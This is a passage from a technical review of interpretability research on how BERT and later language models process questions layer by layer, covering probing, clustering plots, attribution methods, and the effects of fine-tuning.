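The same restriction applies to the answer. When GPT-2 computes the vector at "cats" in the first sentence, it has not yet reached "Emily is a wolf", so that vector cannot encode that "cats" is the answer. Nor can the vectors of the first two sentences encode which of the two is relevant. Both sentences are close to the question and use its words "afraid of", which may be why their vectors are separated from the rest along with the question's.

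Yet GPT-2 solved bAbI almost completely, so it must have worked out the answer at a later position, such as the end of the input or the added list of possible answers. Phase 4 is therefore not necessary for answering a question, since a model can answer correctly even if the answer never stands out within its sentence.

### Wrong answers

Van Aken and colleagues describe two patterns in questions that BERT gets wrong. When the model is fairly confident of its answer, the plots show the same phases as for a correct answer, but around the wrong fact. In one SQuAD example, the model answered "lectures". The question's tokens had clustered with those of the sentence containing that word, while the true supporting fact did not stand out.

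When BERT's confidence is low, the phases do not appear. The vectors still change at each layer, but most tokens stay in a single cloud. In some cases, the topical clusters of the first phase last into the later layers. The researchers say this often happens when the predicted answer is far from the correct one.

In *VisBERT*, van Aken and colleagues divide the failures slightly differently. When a wrong answer is of the right type, the model has often matched the question with the wrong fact. When the type is also wrong, the phases often break down. They also report that clusters blur more as confidence falls. Neither paper counts how many wrong answers follow each pattern, or how many correct answers also have blurred clusters.

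The patterns are of limited use for detecting errors. A confident wrong answer produces a plot much like that of a correct one, so a user has to know the right fact to notice the mistake, and someone who knows that fact usually knows the answer. The plot can still help explain an error once it has been found. An undivided cloud could warn a user who doesn't know the answer, but the answer head's probabilities already do this. The plots would add most if they revealed problems in early layers, which van Aken and colleagues suggest for future work.

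### Inspecting a question in VisBERT

VisBERT is a browser tool with one model for each dataset. The user picks a question from the test data or enters a new question and passage, and the tool displays the model's answer and a PCA plot of one layer. A slider moves through the 12 or 24 layers. Colours distinguish the question, the supporting facts, the predicted answer and the rest of the passage, and the user can hide any of these groups.

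If the user also enters the correct answer, VisBERT treats the sentence containing it as the supporting fact. The SQuAD probe uses the same simplification. For a question like the one about Emily, this would mark only one of the two supporting facts.

Van Aken and colleagues recommend adding distracting sentences to a passage to see whether the plots still progress in the same way. In their example, layer 10 of the SQuAD model shows three groups: irrelevant text, the question with its supporting fact, and the predicted answer. Phases 3 and 4 are therefore visible in the same layer. A user could also reorder the sentences about Emily and check whether the question still clusters with "Wolves are afraid of cats" when that sentence comes last.

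Above the plot, the tool shows an estimate of which phase the current layer belongs to. The researchers intend users to compare this estimate with what they see in the plot, but do not explain how the tool produces it. Users who are told which clusters to expect are also more likely to find them.

### Phases judged by eye

Van Aken and colleagues sampled at random from the test sets, including both correct and incorrect answers, which is better than looking only for good examples. But they do not report how many samples they inspected, so readers cannot tell whether the sequence appears in nearly all correct answers or in a modest majority. The main paper covers two questions in full, which they chose as representative, and the HotpotQA examples are in the supplement.

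They also judged the boundaries between phases by eye, and no score measures whether a phase is present. It would not be hard to define one. For phase 3, let $\bar d_\ell(Q,F)$ be the average distance at layer $\ell$ between the question's tokens and those of the supporting fact, and $\bar d_\ell(Q,O)$ the average distance between the question and the other sentences. The score

$$M_\ell = \frac{\bar d_\ell(Q,O) - \bar d_\ell(Q,F)}{\bar d_\ell(Q,O) + \bar d_\ell(Q,F)}$$

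is positive when the question is closer to its fact. Averaged over a thousand questions in the full 768 dimensions, it would show at which layers the match occurs and how often. Comparing questions whose fact comes first in the passage with those whose fact comes later would separate relevance from position.

A heat map in the 2019 paper summarises the phases by shading each layer according to its probe scores. The researchers appear to have scaled the scores for each task separately, so the darkest layer is the best one for that task, however low its score. HotpotQA can therefore appear to have a clear supporting-fact stage, although the probe never worked well there.

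### The analogy to human reasoning

One of the study's four questions was whether transformers break a question into parts, as people do. Van Aken and colleagues answer by comparing the model's phases to human reading. They liken the topical clusters to a reader's basic knowledge of language, and the links between entities to the connections a reader makes within a text. They compare the last two phases to the way people separate relevant from irrelevant information and gather possible answers.

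*How Does BERT Answer Questions?* cautions that BERT may not follow the steps in the same order as people do. BERT also processes the whole text at once, while people read in sequence, so several phases can run at the same time. The probe curves do overlap, with entity, coreference and relation scores all still rising in the same layers.

The analogy with human reasoning is quite weak evidence that BERT follows a similar process. Van Aken and colleagues compared BERT with a general description of human reasoning and did not observe any readers answering these questions. Almost any successful method would have to process words, connect them, find the relevant part and select an answer. The more the phases overlap, the less they resemble separate steps. Showing that BERT breaks the problem into parts would require evidence that a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, for example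 that changing "Emily is a wolf" to "Emily is a mouse" alters the middle layers first and then the choice of fact. The plots show the order in which patterns appear, but not whether one produces the next.

### Which words matter at each layer

In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how much BERT's answer depends on each word of the passage at each layer. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and on DuoRC, which has longer passages of about 500 words. The models reached F1 scores of 88.73 on SQuAD and 54.80 on DuoRC.

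They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to an output. To apply it at layer $\ell$, they treated the vectors entering that layer as the input and the rest of the network, $f_\ell$, as the function to explain. They scaled the vectors up from zero in 50 equal steps and averaged the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_\ell(i) = h_i \odot \frac{1}{50} \sum_{k=1}^{50} \frac{\partial f_\ell\big(\tfrac{k}{50} H\big)}{\partial h_i}$$

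The length of the resulting vector is the word's importance, and the importances of all the words in the passage add up to one. Layers differed mainly in their few highest-ranked words, so Ramnath and colleagues studied the top five at each layer. They counted how many belonged to the answer, how many also appeared in the question, and how many were within five words of the answer. The table gives these counts as percentages, with the layers numbered from 1.

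| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question words | SQuAD: near answer | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question words | DuoRC: near answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 31.1 |
| 9 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| 11 | 34.3 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
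| 12 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 44.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

On both datasets, question words become less important in deeper layers and the answer becomes more important. Ramnath and colleagues also conclude that the words around the answer gain importance, but only the SQuAD figures support this. On DuoRC, the share for these surrounding words falls by about half between layers 8 and 11 and then doubles at layer 12.

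Ramnath and colleagues infer that the initial layers connect the question with the passage, which seems to contradict van Aken's placement of this step in the third quarter of the layers. But a word's importance at layer 1 depends on everything the later layers do with it. A high value means that the network still depends on that word's vector, not that layer 1 is already using it to find a match. On this reading, the decline suggests that by about layer 10 the network has moved the necessary information from the question words to other positions, which is compatible with a match in layers 7 to 9.

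The changes are gradual, and the answer already has the largest share at layer 1. These figures show no boundary between one phase and the next.

### Rival answers in the late layers

Ramnath and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot one SQuAD example, about how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos have made (the answer is "eight"). At the first layer, similar words such as numbers and team names are close together, and by the fifth, the words of the question, the answer and its context are mixed. From the tenth layer on, "eight" is separate from most of the passage. This sequence resembles van Aken's, although the question and passage mix earlier.

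But the vector for "four", a number from elsewhere in the passage, stays very close to the vector for the answer, "eight", in all 12 layers. The model still answers correctly, and Ramnath and colleagues could not find the layer at which it distinguishes the two. The answer head must distinguish them at the last layer, so the difference probably lies in directions that the plot does not show.

They then examined all questions asking how many or how much, 799 in SQuAD and 310 in DuoRC. They calculated what share of the numbers in a passage ranked among the five most important words. This share rose from 5.6% at the first layer to 15.5% at the last for SQuAD, and from 12.9% to 22.6% for DuoRC. The SQuAD model still gave exactly the right answer to 87.35% of these questions.

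Ramnath and colleagues were surprised because they expected the model to give weight to rival numbers early and then discard them. Their count appears to include the correct number, so part of the rise may come from the answer gaining importance. The rest fits van Aken's observation that other candidates sometimes separate along with the answer. Phase 4 may often be a comparison between a few candidates, with small differences deciding the final choice.

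### When BERT can discard a word

Integrated gradients needs a starting point that represents missing information, and Ramnath and colleagues used a vector of zeros for these results. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) argue in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that zeros are unsuitable for word vectors. They found no clear pattern when they tried the method on a SQuAD question.

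Deleting words has a different problem. If BERT receives only "Stanford University", it will return that as the answer, so a search for the smallest sufficient input keeps the answer and deletes everything else, including the question. BERT may still have used the question when it had the full text.

De Cao and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide which input words BERT can do without, using only the token vectors up to a given layer. For each token $i$ it chooses a value $z_i$, and the method replaces the token's input vector with a learned vector $b$ when $z_i$ is 0:

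$$\hat x_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

Training teaches the classifier to remove as many words as possible while keeping BERT's output nearly the same. If the classifier can remove a word using the vectors up to layer 14, but not using only those up to layer 10, layers 11 to 14 have added the information it needs to identify the word as unnecessary.

They applied this to a 24-layer BERT-large trained on SQuAD. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage mentions both Stanford University, the answer, and the Santa Clara Marriott, where the team stayed. The classifier could discard the hotel only after 13 to 16 layers. These layers are in the first part of the network's third quarter, where van Aken and colleagues place the matching of question and fact. Across the validation data, proper nouns were usually needed until after layer 14, while prepositions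 could be discarded from the first layer. BERT kept its original prediction more than 90% of the time even with over 95% of the tokens masked.

De Cao's results also complicate van Aken's account of wrong answers. When BERT was wrong, the classifier still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was still one of the model's options. A reader could easily miss this in a plot centred on the wrong fact.

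### Similar answer tokens as a sign of correctness

Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, quantified part of the fourth phase. They worked mainly with DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, on SQuAD 2.0 and on SubjQA, whose questions ask about opinions in reviews of things like books, hotels and restaurants. In their plots, made with PCA followed by t-SNE, the answer lay apart from the rest of the passage when the model was right, as in van Aken's study. When it was wrong, both the predicted and the true answer stayed with the rest of the passage. This matches the pattern van Aken found for low-confidence wrong answers, but not the one for confident wrong answers, which do separate from the passage.

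For an answer of $T$ tokens, they computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its vectors:

$$c_\ell = \frac{2}{T(T-1)} \sum_{j<k} \cos\big(\tilde h_j^{(\ell)}, \tilde h_k^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The vectors $\tilde h$ are the token vectors after a PCA that keeps 95% of the variance. Because PCA first subtracts the mean of the whole input, tokens that have moved away from the others in the same direction get a high similarity. The score therefore partly reflects the answer's separation from the other tokens, although it compares only the answer's own tokens. It is undefined for single-token answers, which probably include "detention" and "cats".

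Correct answers had more similar tokens than incorrect ones in the upper layers. On the SQuAD test data, the difference in average similarity was only 0.02 to 0.03 in layers 1 to 4 and not statistically significant, but about 0.09 in layers 5 and 6. On SubjQA, the difference was slightly negative in the first three layers and 0.11 to 0.13 in the last three. In his thesis *Subjective Question Answering*, Muttenthaler (2020) reports tighter clusters for correct answers in the top three layers for both factual and subjective questions.

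Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a small network on the mean and standard deviation of the similarities at every layer to predict whether an answer was correct. They used 700 training and 843 test examples for SQuAD, and 475 training and 1,145 test examples for SubjQA. For comparison, they used simple features such as the answer's length and its word overlap with the question.

| Features | SQuAD, macro F1 | SubjQA, macro F1 |
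|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 45.65 | 42.11 |
| Simple features | 87.23 | 61.90 |
| Token similarity | 49.19 | 69.36 |
| Simple features and token similarity, best version | 88.43 | 76.42 |

On SQuAD, token similarity alone is barely better than always predicting the majority class, and adding it to the simple features gains only 1.2 points. On SubjQA, it is clearly useful. The fourth phase is therefore measurably connected with correct answers, but the strength of this connection varies greatly between datasets and is weakest on SQuAD, which van Aken and colleagues also used.

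The method reaches an accuracy of 91.37% on SQuAD and 80.7% on SubjQA. The majority-class scores in the table imply that always guessing the most common class would be right about 84% and 73% of the time, so the method improves on guessing by 7 or 8 points. One version reached a macro F1 of 90.46 on SubjQA, but only by using information about which answers were correct.

The method also depends on labels more than its title suggests, because the small network learns from examples marked as correct or incorrect. The paper and the thesis also describe the similarities as those of the true answer's tokens, not the predicted answer's. If the classifier used these, it would need the correct answer to check the model's answer. The link between similarity and correctness would still be informative about BERT's layers, but the method could check answers to new questions only if it used the predicted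 tokens instead.

### Keyword matching in Arabic

Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021), in *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, combined van Aken's plots with a test of what the model relies on. In AraBERT, a 12-layer BERT trained on Arabic, they saw a similar progression, beginning with topical clusters in the lower layers. In one example, words for the Quran, its chapters and its verses were still together at layer 5, while other tokens had begun to regroup by their relations in the passage.

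They then shuffled the words of each question together with those of a random sentence and added the result to the passage. A person could easily ignore this meaningless sentence. On the TyDi QA dataset, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 68.94% to 48.47%. Using words from the answer instead of a random sentence lowered it to 44.08%. Averaged over four datasets, the random-sentence distractor cut exact matches by about a third.

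Albilali and colleagues conclude that AraBERT relies on keywords more than on understanding. AraBERT's plots also go through phases, so a model can show phases and still rely on keywords. In phase 3, a question's tokens could cluster with a sentence's tokens largely because the two share words, which would be enough for the question about punishments in the UK and Ireland. To connect the two findings, one could plot the distracted passages and check whether the question's tokens move to the shuffled sentence.

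### Attention heads in newer models

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) studies circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, in newer language models that answer questions from a document. It identifies a few attention heads that reliably indicate which part of the document an answer came from. Van Aken and colleagues hoped to read something similar from phase 3, but this approach doesn't require judging clusters, and users can compare its result with the correct source. The attribution method based on these heads achieved state-of-the-art results on several question-answering benchmarks. Its output also helped to steer a model towards answering from the document instead of from facts stored in its parameters.

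## What fine-tuning changes in each layer

Pre-training includes no questions to answer, so BERT presumably learns during fine-tuning to match a question with a fact and to separate the answer from the other tokens. To see what else fine-tuning changes, van Aken and colleagues ran their probes on BERT models with and without fine-tuning. They concluded that it has little impact on a model's semantic abilities. Later studies broadly support this conclusion for the lower layers, but it is too general for the top layers.

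### Entities, coreference and relations

In BERT-base, training on SQuAD or bAbI barely changed the scores for entities, coreference and relations. BERT-large trained on HotpotQA also scored about the same as the untuned model in most layers. In the last layers, however, it did much worse on entities and coreference, while the untuned model still did well. Van Aken and colleagues show these results only as curves.

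Both results fit the claim if it refers to the network as a whole. The HotpotQA model's earlier layers still contain the information. Its last layers only have to prepare the prediction of where the answer starts and ends, so they don't need to keep every entity's category. Van Aken and colleagues say that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and makes the model lose some information to fit the task, but they did not measure the weights.

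The claim does not hold for applications that use only the last layer's vectors, as many do. It's also unclear why only the HotpotQA model lost entity information, because it differs from the others in both dataset and size. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) excluded BERT-large from *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* because its results varied too much between fine-tuning runs, so a single BERT-large model is weak evidence about HotpotQA training in general. Macro F1 may also exaggerate the loss if the model fails mainly on a few rare categories.

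### Question types

Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on the question-type probe, though it differed by dataset. The SQuAD model beat the untuned BERT-base from layer 5 onwards, the bAbI model lost some of its ability to identify question types, and the HotpotQA model did no better than the untuned BERT-large.

Van Aken and colleagues infer that question type is relevant to SQuAD. This is plausible because a question beginning "how many" rules out most of the passage as a possible answer. But fine-tuning on SQuAD also trains the model on tens of thousands of natural questions, which could make the question vectors easier to classify even if the model never uses the type to choose an answer.

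"How Does BERT Answer Questions?" suggests that the bAbI model loses the ability to distinguish question types because bAbI's sentences are so regular that the model can recognise possible answers from sentence structure and wording. Another possibility is that training on bAbI's tiny vocabulary damages the vectors of natural questions in general. The scores for entities, coreference and relations stay stable, which is evidence against general damage, although those probes use statements more than questions. Probing for question type on bAbI's own questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

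Their explanation for HotpotQA is that BERT-large already learns to recognise question types in pre-training, since both versions solve the task in fairly early layers. Zhou and Srikumar's results offer some support. They fine-tuned five smaller BERT models directly on the same collection of questions, using its 50 detailed types, and trained new probes on the last layer's CLS vector before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the probes' score by 15.9 points for a two-layer BERT (from 68.1% to 84.0%), but only 5.1 points for BERT-base (from 85.2% to 90.4%). Larger models generally gained less, so BERT-large might gain very little. Testing a BERT-large trained on SQuAD would provide the missing comparison. If it also gained nothing, model size would be the likely reason; otherwise, the reason would more likely lie in HotpotQA.

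### Which layers move

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD, on dependency parsing, and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They then repeated Tenney's edge probes. The table shows the untuned model's micro F1 and how it changed after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Probe | Untuned | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
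|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

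Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs and 0.5 between probing runs, so SQuAD's effect on entities, coreference and relations is barely larger than the noise. This agrees with van Aken's BERT-base curves. But SQuAD training lowered the scores for semantic roles, dependencies and parts of speech by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Van Aken's study didn't include these tasks, which are from the same suite, and probing them would have shown a somewhat larger effect. The table has only one score per task, so a loss confined to the last layers wouldn't be visible in it.

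To compare layers without labels, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They took 5,000 tokens and computed the cosine similarity $M_{ij}$ between every pair of vectors, once in the untuned model and once in the tuned one. The score for a layer is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

$$\rho_\ell = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(M_{ij}^{\text{untuned}},\, M_{ij}^{\text{tuned}}\big)$$

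A score of 1 means the tokens kept the same pattern of similarities, even if the whole space rotated. On Wikipedia sentences, the SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to about layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The MNLI model still scored 0.84 at the second-to-last layer, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. A few outlier dimensions can dominate cosine similarity in BERT, so these scores may not reflect changes in the other dimensions.

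The SQuAD model diverges at about the layer where van Aken's third phase begins. The first two phases would then come largely from pre-training, and the last two from fine-tuning.

Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. SQuAD performance dropped significantly only when three or fewer layers could change. With the bottom eight layers frozen, the model answered nearly as well, even though layers 5 to 8 could not improve. This weakens the argument that SQuAD needs the better question-type information van Aken found from layer 5 onwards. The top four layers may extract the question type themselves, or the task may not need the improvement.

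In a separate experiment, upper layers were removed before fine-tuning. A five-layer BERT performed comparably to the full model on SQuAD, and three layers were enough for MNLI. If a five-layer model goes through the same four phases, it must fit them into fewer layers, so the task does not require the phases to occur where they do in the 12-layer model.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's vectors much more on text like the fine-tuning data. The SQuAD model's vectors differed considerably more from the original model's on SQuAD questions and passages than on Wikipedia sentences. Van Aken's entity and coreference probes don't include questions, so their stable scores may underestimate how much the vectors change when the model answers one.

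### Sentence-level properties

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, studied properties of whole sentences in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers all share the same weights. They fine-tuned each model on four tasks, including SQuAD, judgements of grammaticality (CoLA) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). Their linear probes covered three of Jawahar's ten tasks (swapped words, a replaced word and swapped clauses), using either the CLS vector or the mean of all token vectors. For BERT-base with the mean vector, the average changes in accuracy were, in percentage points:

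| Probe | SQuAD, layers 0–6 | SQuAD, layers 7–12 | CoLA, layers 7–12 | SST-2, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | −0.54 | −1.66 | +1.45 | −3.24 |
| Replaced word | −0.28 | −1.73 | −0.29 | −1.09 |
| Swapped clauses | −0.03 | +0.10 | +0.29 | −0.85 |

Again, most of the change is in the upper half of the layers. RoBERTa lost about twice as many points as BERT after SQuAD training, 3.1 on swapped words and 3.6 on replaced words, so the size of the effect in BERT doesn't reliably predict its size in similar models. Averaging over six layers may also hide a larger drop in the last one or two.

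Mosbach and colleagues attached the original output layer for predicting masked words to encoders fine-tuned on CoLA and SST-2, and the predictions became worse. They traced the damage to the last layers by putting the original layers back one at a time from the top. This does not prove that those layers had lost information about language, because the output layer was trained on vectors in their original arrangement, and fine-tuning may only have rearranged them.

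### Distances between labelled groups

Zhou and Srikumar examined how fine-tuning moves groups of vectors that share a label. They compared the distances between groups before and after fine-tuning, measuring each distance as the width of the widest gap a flat boundary can leave between two groups. Their tasks covered parts of speech, dependency labels, question types and prepositions, classified both by the role of the phrase in its scene and by the preposition's own function.

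In BERT-base, fine-tuning generally moved the groups farther apart, even when a linear classifier could already separate them. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 81.1% on preposition roles and from 93.4% to 95.7% on parts of speech. When the model was fine-tuned on one task and tested on another, the effect depended on which distinctions the two tasks shared. The table gives the results for preposition function, which has 40 labels. The middle column shows the average change in distance between a label and its nearest neighbour.

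| Fine-tuned on | Change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24 |

A part-of-speech tagger gives all prepositions the same tag, so its training moves them together, and all 40 labels ended up closer to a neighbour. The bAbI model could have lost question types for a similar reason, if its training moves together questions that it doesn't need to distinguish.

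Fine-tuning moved the vectors much less in the lower layers than in the upper ones. On a PCA plot of how far each part-of-speech group moved, the movements spanned about 4 by 6 units at layer 2 and 25 by 20 at layer 12. To test whether the groups kept their overall arrangement, Zhou and Srikumar correlated the distances between all pairs of groups before and after tuning. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning largely preserves the original structure. That conclusion seems too strong where the correlation is lowest, since at 0.5 the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

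### What a lower probe score can mean

A probe may score lower after fine-tuning because the model has discarded the information, moved it to another token or made it harder to read. The whole text can probably be recovered, in principle, from BERT's vectors, in which case no information is strictly lost. In practice, researchers call a property lost if no reasonable probe can read it from any of the vectors, so a low score from one probe on one set of tokens isn't enough to show a loss.

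Fine-tuning can move information between tokens, as Mosbach's CoLA results show. In BERT's upper layers, CoLA training raised the swapped-word score by 4.7 points when the probe used CLS, but by only 1.5 when it used the mean of all tokens. CoLA training makes CLS represent the whole sentence, and in RoBERTa, CLS also spread its attention over more tokens in the last three layers. Much of the gain at CLS therefore probably came from information that the other tokens already held. If information instead moved away from a token, a researcher who probed only that token would see what looked like forgetting. Such a move is unlikely to explain BERT's losses after SQuAD training, which were about as large with the mean vector as with CLS.

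Zhou and Srikumar's preposition result looks more like information becoming harder to read. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, flat boundaries could still separate all 40 preposition functions in the data, but the gaps between them were smaller and the probe made more mistakes on new examples.

In their study of semantic classes, Zhao and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT vectors with probes trained on the untuned model, then with new probes trained on the tuned vectors. The old probes did especially badly in the top layers, partly because fine-tuning had moved the vectors away from those the probes were trained on. A new probe on layer 11 of a BERT tuned for part-of-speech tagging scored 0.735, still 0.100 below the untuned model. Retraining can recover information that has only moved to new directions in the same vector, so the remaining gap suggests that some information was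 lost or became harder to extract.

Van Aken and colleagues trained new probes for each model, and these could learn curved boundaries. Neither a rotation of the space nor reduced linear separability alone can therefore explain the HotpotQA model's losses. But each probe received only the marked names or mentions, so some of the information may have moved to other tokens. Probes on the neighbouring tokens or on the mean of all the sentence's token vectors would test this.

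### Instruction tuning and low-rank tuning

Newer text-generating models usually go through instruction tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and good responses. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and Mistral-7B before and after this training. Its measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between examples, as Merchant's method does, and equals 1 if their pattern is unchanged. In the largest OLMo2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer, so the change was small and concentrated near the output.

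Full fine-tuning on a single task shows a similar pattern. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and two Llama models on SQuAD and five other datasets. For every model and task, the vectors changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. In all six pairs that *The Convergence Gap* (2026) compares, the instruction-tuned model's next-token prediction settles in a later layer than the untuned version's.

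The weights also tend to change more towards the top, though this depends on which weights are measured. Zhao, Gong and colleagues measured only attention weights, and found that in OLMo2-13B these changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changed the feed-forward networks substantially more than the attention weights in three Llama models.

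Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) works differently. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank $r$, the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, limits how many independent directions the update can use. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) used CKA to measure the similarity between the vectors that such an update adds and the model's original vectors. It was lowest at layer 18, in the middle of the network, at 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 at layers 32 and 38. CKA ignores the size of the addition, so these values don't show that the middle layers changed most. In one condition with rank 4, the sum of the original and added vectors still had a CKA of 0.999 with the original.

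How far the upper layers move also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025), which tests another method that updates only a small part of each weight matrix, found that for sentiment and grammaticality tasks, the upper layers moved further from the original as the rank increased. For two paraphrase recognition tasks, even the last layer stayed close to the original.

The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that weight changes grew towards the upper layers, but that changes in the middle layers correlated best with improved performance. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by placing LoRA updates in only some layers while keeping the number of trainable parameters about the same. On school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 28% with updates in all layers and 37.5% with updates in only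 one fifth of them. They call this fifth upper-middle, although their notation places it second from the bottom. OLMo2-1B scored 19% with updates in all layers and 13.5% with updates in only the top fifth.

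## Whether the model uses what probes and plots reveal

A probe can read a property from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. With the eight vectors $(\pm 1, \pm 10, \pm 10)$, a probe can read the sign of the second coordinate perfectly, but the answer head $S = (5, 0, 0)$ has zero weight on that coordinate. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on the pipeline that finding a linguistic pattern in BERT does not show how the model uses it, and that a pattern may be present even if a probe fails to find it. To learn what the output depends on, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the output changes.

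### Properties the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained models on only the MNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so encoding it doesn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for tense.

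The probes did equally well after both kinds of training. For one recurrent network, accuracy was 81.0% after past-tense training and 81.1% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for subject number and object number gave similar results. Much of the information the probes found came from the models' pre-trained word vectors. When the same network started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61% in both conditions, still above chance.

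In an artificial version of the task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

None of these models was a transformer, but the finding about pre-trained word vectors is relevant to fine-tuned BERT, which also inherits information from earlier training. In van Aken's study, SQuAD training barely changed the entity, coreference and relation scores. We would expect this if fine-tuning left the inherited information in place, whether or not the model uses it to answer questions.

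### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model performs. They begin by training a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from BERT-base's last-layer vectors. The classifier has a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class. They then project every token vector onto the directions that the classifier ignores. If the rows of $W$ are independent, the projection is

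$$h' = \big(I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W\big)\, h$$

Now $Wh' = 0$ for every token, so this classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. Another classifier might still predict the property from other directions, so they train a new one on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat. They stop when a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class. They call this procedure iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Finally, BERT's output layer receives the altered vectors and predicts a word at each position.

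Any large change to the vectors could make the predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they restored the correct labels by attaching a learned vector for each label, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the removed property was probably responsible for the loss. They call this control selectivity, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

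The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is the extra accuracy lost by removing the property instead of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was high, about 94%, because in this experiment the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed | Extra damage |
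|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 44.2 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 27.7 |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 9.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | −0.5 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.5 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can detect but that word prediction does not depend on. The probe for phrase starts beat guessing the most common class by 26 points, yet removing the property slightly improved word prediction. This result applies only to the last layer, and BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

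Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance (Spearman correlation about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation. INLP also removed far more directions for some properties than for others, which makes their importance hard to compare.

The drop in accuracy from 94% to 7% is much weaker evidence that BERT uses dependency labels than it appears. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

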